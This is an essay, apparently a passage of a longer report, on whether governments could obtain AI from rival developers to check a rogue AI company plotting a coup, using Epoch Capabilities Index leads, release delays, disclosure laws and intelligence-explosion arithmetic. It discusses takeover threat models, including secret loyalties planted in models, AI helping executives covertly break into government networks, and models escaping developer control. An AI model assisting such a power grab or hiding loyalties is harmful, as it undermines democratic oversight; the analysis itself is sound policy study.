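One difficulty is that a single general-purpose model may be good at all four, so a company would have to separate the uses with filters and permissions. These can block legitimate users, as Hugging Face found when commercial models blocked its analysis of the attack. *Model access for third parties* lists several reasons why outsiders may end up with weaker AI than insiders, including such safeguards and companies releasing a model late or never. Companies can give trusted defenders fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but then somebody has to decide whom to trust. Forethought proposes that several parties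 monitor the use of the most dangerous capabilities, so that the company doesn't decide alone.

Hadshar especially wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have the best AI. She told Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview that existing checks on power evolved over centuries to work at human speed and might not work at AI speed. Journalists could use AI to investigate what companies were doing in secret, and a legislature would no longer have to rely on the executive's analysis. An auditor could run the same tests on each recipient's model to confirm that none had received a weaker version.

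Davidson told AXRP that coup leaders would gain a big strategic advantage if they could deny their opponents similarly powerful AI. He was talking about heads of state, but the same should hold for a company's leaders. With good AI, a court could work through the evidence and issue an order sooner, and a legislature might notice the threat sooner, which would shorten perhaps the longest delay in the timing condition. The court still could not defend a network or command soldiers.

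Hadshar raises the objection that her own proposals may only change who is able to seize power. Government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely, but it may also help officials abuse their position. Similarly, audits for secret loyalties might expose a mechanism that a well-meaning company had hidden in its models to switch them off if a government misused them. She replies that the framers of the US Constitution faced the same problem and kept adding checks until they thought the system balanced. She also hopes that AI will help the large majority who would lose from a coup organise against it, though it could help the plotters organise too. The objection seems strongest against giving new powers to the executive alone, and weaker against spreading access across courts, legislators of all parties and the press.

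### Whether keeping rivals level makes AI less safe

The most direct way to guarantee a counterweight would be to keep several companies equally capable. Cotra is wary of this because it would leave each of them less time for safety work. A company six months ahead can spend three months checking a new model for dangerous behaviour and still be in front. If it is only one month ahead, the same checks would put it two months behind. The internal transparency essay quotes a letter, signed by more than 1,400 employees of frontier developers, which says that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

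Selling internal models would make the race closer, since rivals could use the leader's model for research or train their own models on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public release, though on balance it still favours release. It suggests that developers could block customers from using the model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. But that would also stop the sale rule from keeping rivals close to the leader.

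The internal transparency essay expects the opposite effect in the long run. If every company could use the best research model, none would gain much by paying to build it. Each would rather let a competitor pay, so investment in automating AI research would fall. But companies also earn a lot of money from models that write code, and would want to improve them anyway. The essay accepts this, and also that its rule would probably speed up AI progress in the short term by bringing laggards back into the race. A slowdown would also be harder to agree on among many companies than among a few.

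Extra time makes AI safer only if the leading developer uses it for safety work. A rogue developer would use it to prepare a coup, and the state cannot know in advance whether the leader will be careful or rogue. Keeping rivals level therefore guards against a coup but somewhat raises the risk of accidents. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely one thinks a coup is compared with a loss of control over AI, and nobody has good estimates for either.

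Daniel Kokotajlo proposes avoiding the trade-off by slowing everyone down. Under his plan, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it, the United States and China would agree to prohibit rapid intelligence explosions and to publish the research done in frontier training data centres. Superintelligence would then arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years, and companies in several countries could reach similar levels without racing. Other researchers could see how companies trained their models, which would make it much harder to insert secret loyalties. But *Total research transparency would be nice*, which is sympathetic to the plan, calls this openness "a very tall order". Companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A government worried about a coup in the next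 two years could not count on such a treaty.

### Whether wider access would arm the wrong people

The other drawback of sharing AI is that dangerous people may get it. Anton Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if a follower stayed about four months behind American companies and gave its models away, American defenders would have four months to prepare before every terrorist and hostile state had the same dangerous capabilities. The short lag that would make a free model useful to a state looking for a counterweight would also make it useful to terrorists.

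Forethought argues that the risk of a coup is highest when only one actor has access to a dangerous capability. The risk is much lower when everyone has access, but then terrorists and foreign enemies have the capability too. Companies could try to deny it to everyone by training their models to refuse, but anyone who got around the refusals would then be the only one to have it. For the most dangerous capabilities, Forethought therefore prefers to give access to several trusted bodies that watch one another.

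*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying public release in most cases. Its author thinks the risk of people causing a catastrophe by misusing Mythos-level models is quite low, and that releasing models in small steps lets many more defenders prepare. For future models, the answer may depend on the threat. Biological weapons are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders. The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but argues that giving a model only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of release, because society learns less about what AI can do.

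Selected partners may be enough for the narrower purpose of checking a rogue developer, if they include several parts of the state and the company cannot drop them at will. The post also considers keeping public models well behind internal ones, to give defenders with early access the largest possible advantage. This might be the best protection against terrorists, but a company that turned rogue would have the same advantage over every part of the state to which it had not given access.

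## How close the leading developers have been

Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years, and most of the optimists assume something similar. Checking this requires comparing models that companies released years apart and evaluated on different tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

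### How the index works

Researchers mostly measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100%. A single benchmark is useful for comparing models only for a while, because nearly every model fails it at first and the leading models all score close to 100% later. The ECI covers a longer period by combining more than 50 benchmarks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces it back to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

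The method gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$. It gives each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which is how sharply scores rise as models become more capable. The expected score is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit all its results. This lets it compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, if results from enough other models connect the benchmarks.

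On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, one at 155 would score 73% and one at 160 would score 88%. A model at 170 would score 98.2% and one at 175 would score 99.3%. A five-point gap in capability therefore changes the score by 23 percentage points in the middle of the benchmark but by only about one at the top, where chance could easily hide the difference.

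Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. If that still holds, a model eight points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long.

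### Turning points into months

To turn a gap in points into time, one divides it by the speed at which the top score has been rising. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So

$$\text{lead in months} \approx 12 \times \frac{\text{gap in points}}{14}$$

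At that rate, a six-point gap is about five months of progress, and a twelve-point gap is about ten. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by six points a year, so in 2023 a six-point gap would have been a year of progress.

This conversion is rough and may overstate leads. In 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, which the formula converts to almost seven months, but it put their average lag at four months. The two estimates probably differ partly because the frontier was moving faster than usual. The top score rose at about 18 points a year between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and its GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

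The online essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, that the size of an ECI point depends on the assumptions in the statistical model. It compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. It adds that the 2024 acceleration might come from how people build benchmarks, which would make the figure of 14 points a year doubtful too. This criticism of the formula seems right to me, but it matters less for a simpler measure, the number of days before another company matched a record. That measure depends only on the order of the scores and their dates.

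### Who has led, and for how long

GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay at the top, 98 days, and by June 2026 the median stay was about seven weeks.

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have ever led. Epoch AI's September 2026 table, which lists the company behind each leading model, shows nine changes of company between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times" since Claude 3 Opus took it, but 17 is Epoch AI's count of the models that had led since GPT-4, and many of them replaced an older model from the same company. OpenAI was in front for about 86% of the time, including three unbroken runs of roughly six or seven months since September 2024.

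So seven weeks understates how long one company stays ahead of the others. But a company can hold the top spot for six months without having a six-month lead, because a rival may be just behind the whole time. A state would want to know the lead time, which the same table gives for seven of OpenAI's records as the number of days until another company released something at least as good.

| OpenAI model | Released | First match from another company | Days later |
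|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

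Most of the leads after GPT-4 lasted between three and a half and four and a half months. Some lead times depend on tiny differences in score. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days, so one could fairly count o3's lead as 84 days instead of 216. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score, so GPT-4's lead may have lasted longer than a year. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a new lead, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

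Cotra's "few months" therefore holds up well for released models, at least among companies that are competing for customers.

### One table, with its errors

In mid-2026 Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 155.1 and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta at 148.9. If scores rise 14 points a year, Anthropic was about a week behind OpenAI, Google about five months behind, and xAI between ten and eleven months behind.

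The figure for xAI probably overstates its lag, because Grok 4.3 Beta was not xAI's best model. In the September table, the older Grok 4.20 has 152.1 points, which would put xAI about eight months behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

The error ranges matter more. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from 158.4 to 170.3, and its range for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 152.5 to 163.0. If OpenAI's true score was at the top of its range and Google's at the bottom, OpenAI was 15 months ahead. If the reverse was true, Google was four months ahead. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the uncertainty around the five-month estimate means that OpenAI was probably some months ahead and may not have been ahead at all. The range for Grok 4.3 Beta ended at 155.3, below the bottom of the range for GPT-5.5 Pro, so Grok was the weaker model.

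It was unclear even whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead. When Fable 5 came out, ProPakistani reported that it had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind in the mid-2026 table and 0.8 points ahead in September. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, which can change the score of an unchanged model. On the mid-2026 scores, the lead had changed companies eight times since GPT-4, rather than nine.

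### The newest scores

By 1 September 2026, the field behind the two leaders had become crowded. The table shows each company's highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's data on that date and its gap to Fable 5, converted to time at 14 points a year.

| Company | Best model | ECI (90% range) | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.7 |
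| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 6.3 |

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, ranked Google seventh among developers, behind the two leaders, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's newest model early that month, scored 157 on the ECI. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Argon scored 166, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place at 169. Measured against 169, Google's lag had shrunk from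 about ten months to less than three in roughly six weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record score of 174 on the ECI, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That was five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra's 169, which converts to a lead of more than four months. OpenAI closed the gap about a week later, having released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two models as roughly tied at the top of the ECI.

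OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, since it presumably did not make four months of progress in that week. Google must likewise have been well into Gemini 4 while it looked ten months behind. Scores for released models depend on when companies release them as well as on what the companies can do.

Other rankings from November agree on the top two but not on their order. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 60 and 59. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. They thought Google's Gemini 4 Neon was an impressive improvement but still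 overrated.

Fable 5.2 was also well above trend. Extending the line from earlier reasoning models gives about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Bogaart and her co-authors caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. If progress really has sped up, each point on the scale is worth fewer months than the formula implies.

In the same month, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) described a new way of calculating the scores that allows two models to be compared directly. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, with which it had tied in October, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which had been three points lower. So a gap of three points, or about two and a half months, may now be enough to be confident about which model is ahead.

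The new method also has a weakness, which Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Its scores depend on how Epoch AI handles perfect results, because the formula above never quite reaches 100% and a perfect result has to be treated as something slightly lower. On the invented benchmark, treating it as 99% implies a capability of 173, and treating it as 99.9% implies almost 185. Results from harder benchmarks would pull the final score back towards a sensible value, but the problem is worst for the strongest models, which are the ones that matter here.

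### Equal scores, unequal usefulness

A state would want a counterweight for particular jobs, and two models with similar overall scores can differ on any one of them. Soon after GPT-6 Astra's release, Lee broke down its scores in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The model led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167.

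The version of the index that covers only cybersecurity is probably the most relevant one for defending networks. In October, Mantell and Stewart gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the same score on it, 171, though they warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. If either company had turned rogue that month, the other could have offered the state a model about as good at hacking and at stopping hackers, at least judging by released models.

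Models' performance is harder to judge on longer, vaguer tasks. Hong gave six models tasks taken from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. An agency that chose a model as a counterweight by ECI score alone could still get one that does poor analysis.

Companies can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and they may report only their good results. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards to limit the effect of this selective reporting, but it accepts that it will overestimate some models. No benchmark in the index measures whether a model could help executives take over a government, or help officials stop them.

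### What companies have before they release it

The ECI dates a model from its release, but by then its developer has usually been using it for some time. Several cases have at least one firm date.

- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet.** Anthropic released it on 20 June 2024, about three months after finishing development.
- **o3.** OpenAI demonstrated it on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later.
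- **Claude Mythos Preview.** Staff had it from February 2026, and the public was still waiting four months later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that partners were already using it to find and fix bugs when Anthropic announced it in April.
- **An OpenAI prototype.** This is the unreleased model from the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026. The attack began on 9 July, the day OpenAI released its newest public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had a successor or a sibling running within days of that release at the latest.
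- **Gemini 4 Argon.** Google's partners had it 13 days before the public did. Google's own staff must have had it for longer.

In a more recent case, Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* on 7 November that a research system run by an outside organisation called PSI had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing.

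Three to four months seems a reasonable guess for a typical delay, but I'm not very confident in it. Companies rarely say when their staff started using a model, so most of these figures are minimums. The delays that became public may also be unusual, and the US government's limits on releases lengthened some of them in June 2026.

The leads change if models are dated from when they were first known to exist instead of from their release. By release date, Google took the lead on 31 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 144.6, and held it for 16 days. But OpenAI had demonstrated o3, which scores 147.1, three months earlier. Unless OpenAI improved o3 a great deal before releasing it, Google led only because o3 was not yet on sale. Dating o3 from its demonstration also increases the time a rival took to match it from 216 days to 333, almost as long as GPT-4's lead.

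The second figure is unfair to Google because it leaves out the time Google must have had Gemini 3 Pro before releasing it. If that delay was also 117 days, the true lead was 216 days after all.

### Why a rival's hidden model may not help the state

The o3 example can be put as a rule. Let $L$ be the lead time between two companies' releases, $d_1$ the leader's delay between having a model and releasing it, and $d_2$ the rival's delay. Then

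$$\text{rival's true lag} = L + d_1 - d_2$$

$$\text{lag of a state with only released models} = L + d_1$$

If two companies release equally good models on the same day, and each has had its model for four months, neither is ahead of the other. The state, which gets the models only on release, is four months behind both. At the usual pace of progress, that is nearly five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Any extra lead from AI speeding up its own research would add to this gap.

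Mythos gives some idea of the size of such a gap. It scores 165 on the cybersecurity index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026, and 162 for GPT-5.5, which followed on 23 April. If the February version of Mythos was about as strong as the one that Epoch AI scored, a government relying on OpenAI's models would have been eight points behind Anthropic's staff for about seven weeks, and three points behind after GPT-5.5 came out. During this period Anthropic was warning people about Mythos and sharing it with partners, which leaders with worse intentions would not have done.

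A rogue developer could also extend its delay indefinitely by releasing nothing. Its best public score would stay the same while other companies passed it, and to outsiders it would look like a struggling company. Google looked somewhat like this between February and October 2026. There is no reason to suspect Google of wrongdoing, but the public scores could not have shown whether its research was going badly or it was holding back its best work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests using the method to detect sudden accelerations in AI capability. That should work for models that outsiders can test, but an acceleration inside a secretive company would not show up until somebody tested its models.

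AI companies can track their own unreleased models more easily than governments, which normally can't score them on a scale like the ECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online reference notes, Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, which it can use to track its unreleased models. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

The rival's unreleased model would help the state only if the rival gave the state access to it. This is possible in principle, since Anthropic and Google have given partners models before the public got them, and METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its release. In each case the developer chose who got access and when. A state with a standing agreement for early access could shorten its own lag by the time it would otherwise spend waiting for the rival's release. This is the cheapest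 improvement available to the state because it requires no research or new chips.

### What developers must disclose

Few rules require a developer to tell anyone about a model it has not released. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) probably goes furthest. It has been in force since January 2026 and covers companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

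These larger companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public doesn't see these summaries. Companies have to publish a report on a specific model only when they make that model available to others. New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

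The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching it, or of learning that it will. These developers must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But these duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market. Kwon and Casper warned that the duties may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own purposes.

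Neither California nor the EU requires companies to disclose how far their best internal models are ahead of their public ones. An official reading a California summary would learn something about the risks the company had assessed, but could not calculate $d_1$ from it.

The California law's definition of catastrophic risk also fits a coup poorly. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, where a model helps someone build weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A model that helps its developer's chief executive take over the government, on the executive's instructions, is under both human oversight and its developer's control. A company could plausibly leave this risk out of the summary, and if it lied, the maximum penalty would be $1 million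 per violation.

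## Whether a lead of months would become a large lead in capability

Once a rogue developer's AI began to speed up AI research, the size of the developer's lead in capability would depend on how fast its research went and on whether its rivals sped up at about the same time.

### Lead time multiplied by speed

The earlier example, in which a three-month lead grew into thirty months' worth of progress, follows a simple rule. Let $s$ be the leader's speed-up factor from month 0 and $L$ its lead time in months. Until the follower reaches the same point and speeds up too, at month $L$, the capability gap at month $t$, in months of normal progress, is

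$$G(t) = L + (s - 1)\,t$$

At month $L$ this comes to

$$G = L \times s$$

because the leader has just spent $L$ months moving at $s$ times the normal pace, and the follower has yet to make any of that progress.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough idea of the size of such gaps. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, a gap of $G$ months multiplies the time horizon by $2^{G/3.6}$. The table shows the result for a three-month lead.

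| Speed-up factor | Gap (months of normal progress) | Leader's task length relative to the follower's | Leader's tasks if the follower's AI manages 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.8 times | 48 hours, or six working days |
| 3 | 9 | 5.7 times | About 150 hours, or four working weeks |
| 9 | 27 | About 180 times | About 4,900 hours, or more than two working years |

The last row extrapolates far beyond anything public models have done. It also treats the doubling time of late 2026 as normal. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), a paper by 22 researchers from universities, policy groups and AI companies, puts the earlier doubling time at about seven months, which is longer. If seven months is the normal pace, a factor of 9 makes the leader's tasks about 14 times as long, rather than 180.

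Task length is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do for its owner. METR (2026) warns that people cannot necessarily hand over every task shorter than a model's 50% time horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Secretly breaking into a ministry's network probably requires that level of reliability, because one failure could alert officials.

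### When the follower speeds up or the leader stalls

The follower in this model gets no benefit from faster research until it has caught up with where the leader was at month 0. If both companies sped up by the same factor on the same day, the capability gap would stay at three months of progress at the old pace, but the follower would close that distance sooner. At a factor of 9, the lead time would shrink from three months to about ten days.

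A follower that gets most of the speed-up can still fall further behind. If the leader progressed at 9 times the normal rate and the follower at 7 times, a three-month gap would grow to nine months of normal progress after three months. If the follower never sped up at all, perhaps because the leader had sabotaged it, the gap after a year would be 99 months of normal progress, or more than eight years.

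The leader's progress might also flatten. Suppose it runs at nine times the normal rate for three months and then stops. The follower starts its own fast period at month 3 and catches up at month 6. For more than four of those six months, the leader is ahead by at least nine months' worth of progress at the normal rate. A state that could hold out until month 6 would get a rival's model as good as the rogue developer's. But if the rogue developer's leaders needed only four months to act, the rival's catching up later would hardly matter to them.

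Real acceleration would probably be gradual, so $L \times s$ overstates the gap if $s$ is the leader's current speed. If the follower retraces the leader's path exactly $L$ months later, the gap equals the progress the leader made in the last $L$ months, so $s$ should be the leader's average speed over that period.

### Three years of progress in four months

The factor of 9 comes from Tom Davidson's fast case, in which better software alone brings 36 months of progress in the first four months after automation. He gave this case a 40% chance. Forethought notes that a company with a four-month lead at that point would be ahead by roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which came out about three years apart.

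The estimate leaves out extra computing power. Buying more chips, or moving chips from serving customers to research, would speed up progress further. A rogue developer might find it easy to move chips, since it would care less about losing customers than an ordinary company does. But Davidson's 40% applies only once AI has automated all AI research, which had not happened by November 2026, and even then it leaves a 60% chance of slower progress.

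Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, published a calculation that gives a slower start. They represent the quality of AI software by $A$ and the research labour available by $E$. The rate of improvement is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps, and $\beta$ how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After full automation the researchers are AI systems, so better software means more or better researchers. The calculation assumes that $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, which makes the growth rate of $A$ proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. That rate rises over time if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1.

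Ho and Whitfill estimated $r$ from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

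Three years of software progress at today's pace is eight doublings, which would take almost 17 months in this calculation. In Davidson's fast case, a similar amount of progress takes four months. One likely reason for the difference is that the calculation starts from today's pace and includes no sudden jump when the AI workforce takes over. Such a jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could already support the equivalent of at least two million human researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models.

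If a follower is always three months behind, the same numbers give a gap of about six months' worth of software progress after a year and about sixteen months' worth after 17 months. Multiplying the three-month lead by the final speed would have given thirty months' worth. So a state could get fairly comparable AI from the follower for most of the first year, but it would have much less time to do so once the acceleration became obvious.

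### What could hold the leader back

People who doubt that the gap would grow this much usually point to diminishing returns. Easy discoveries come first, and many fields have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ are all above 1, but two of their three 90% intervals extend well below 1, one down to 0.38. If $\lambda$ were 0.7 and $\beta$ were 1, each doubling would take about 23% longer than the one before. A three-month lead would then amount to less progress as time went on.

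The historical data are also hard to interpret. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from more chips, which would make the true $r$ lower than estimated. Most estimates also omit improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the true $r$ higher.

Another limit is the computing power that experiments need. AI researchers might think of good ideas quickly but still have to wait for chips to test them. Chan and colleagues report an analysis which found that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must, since researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests. If chips rather than ideas limit progress, a rival with slightly worse AI and more chips might keep up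 with a rogue developer.

The longest training runs last three months or more, so a leader three months ahead might complete only one new full run before its rival reached the same starting point. The leader could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, though it isn't clear how much more capable that would make its models.

Some research work may be impossible to automate. If AI did part of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, that part would have to be at least two thirds of the work for progress to be three times as fast, and at least eight ninths for it to be nine times as fast. The remaining work may well be the work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*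 (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even a leader that overcame all these limits would gain more in some areas than in others. AI can test a change to a computer program in seconds, but experiments in biology are slow, and factories take time to build. Two years' worth of extra AI progress could therefore make a rogue developer's AI much better at hacking and planning well before it led to new weapons. So the state needs a comparable model for defending networks more urgently than one for weapons research.

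### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

The most detailed evidence about a leading developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, including test results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

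The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

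Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the finding fits what Anthropic has reported about its own work. Chan and colleagues cite its figures that AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. They also cite its figures showing that the share of research and development work AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Even if that 26% had taken no time, progress would have been only about 1.35 times as fast. For progress to be twice as fast, AI would also have had to speed up the work that people still led, or something other than AI would have had to contribute.

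If a rogue developer's progress sped up by a factor of 2, a three-month lead would equal about six months of progress at the earlier pace, provided that rivals had not sped up. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speedup gives about four to nine months. With a gap of this size, a rival's model would be noticeably worse than the rogue developer's, but probably still useful for most defensive work.

Some of Anthropic's acceleration was probably catching up. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic also started behind on the public index. Epoch AI's scores from around the end of 2025 put Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 150 points and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154. About a year later,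 Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174. Anthropic had therefore gained 24 points while the top score rose by 20. The usual gain is 14 points a year, so Anthropic moved at about 1.7 times the usual pace and the frontier at about 1.4 times. This comparison is rough, because Epoch AI changed its method in between and Fable 5.2 was above trend. A company that starts behind has to move faster than its rivals to catch up, and doing so doesn't show that it would pull away afterwards.

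The measurements also mostly cover tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI warned that the 2024 acceleration in AI progress may have been smaller for work that is harder to check. Running a coup would involve a lot of such work, such as judging which generals would cooperate.

### How forecasters responded

METR's results surprised people who already expected rapid progress. Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the results implied a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. They now expect that in 2027 a company will have AI that it would choose, working without humans, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They call their analysis of why the model was wrong preliminary.

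Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimate is close enough to the threshold that either Anthropic or Cotra could be right.

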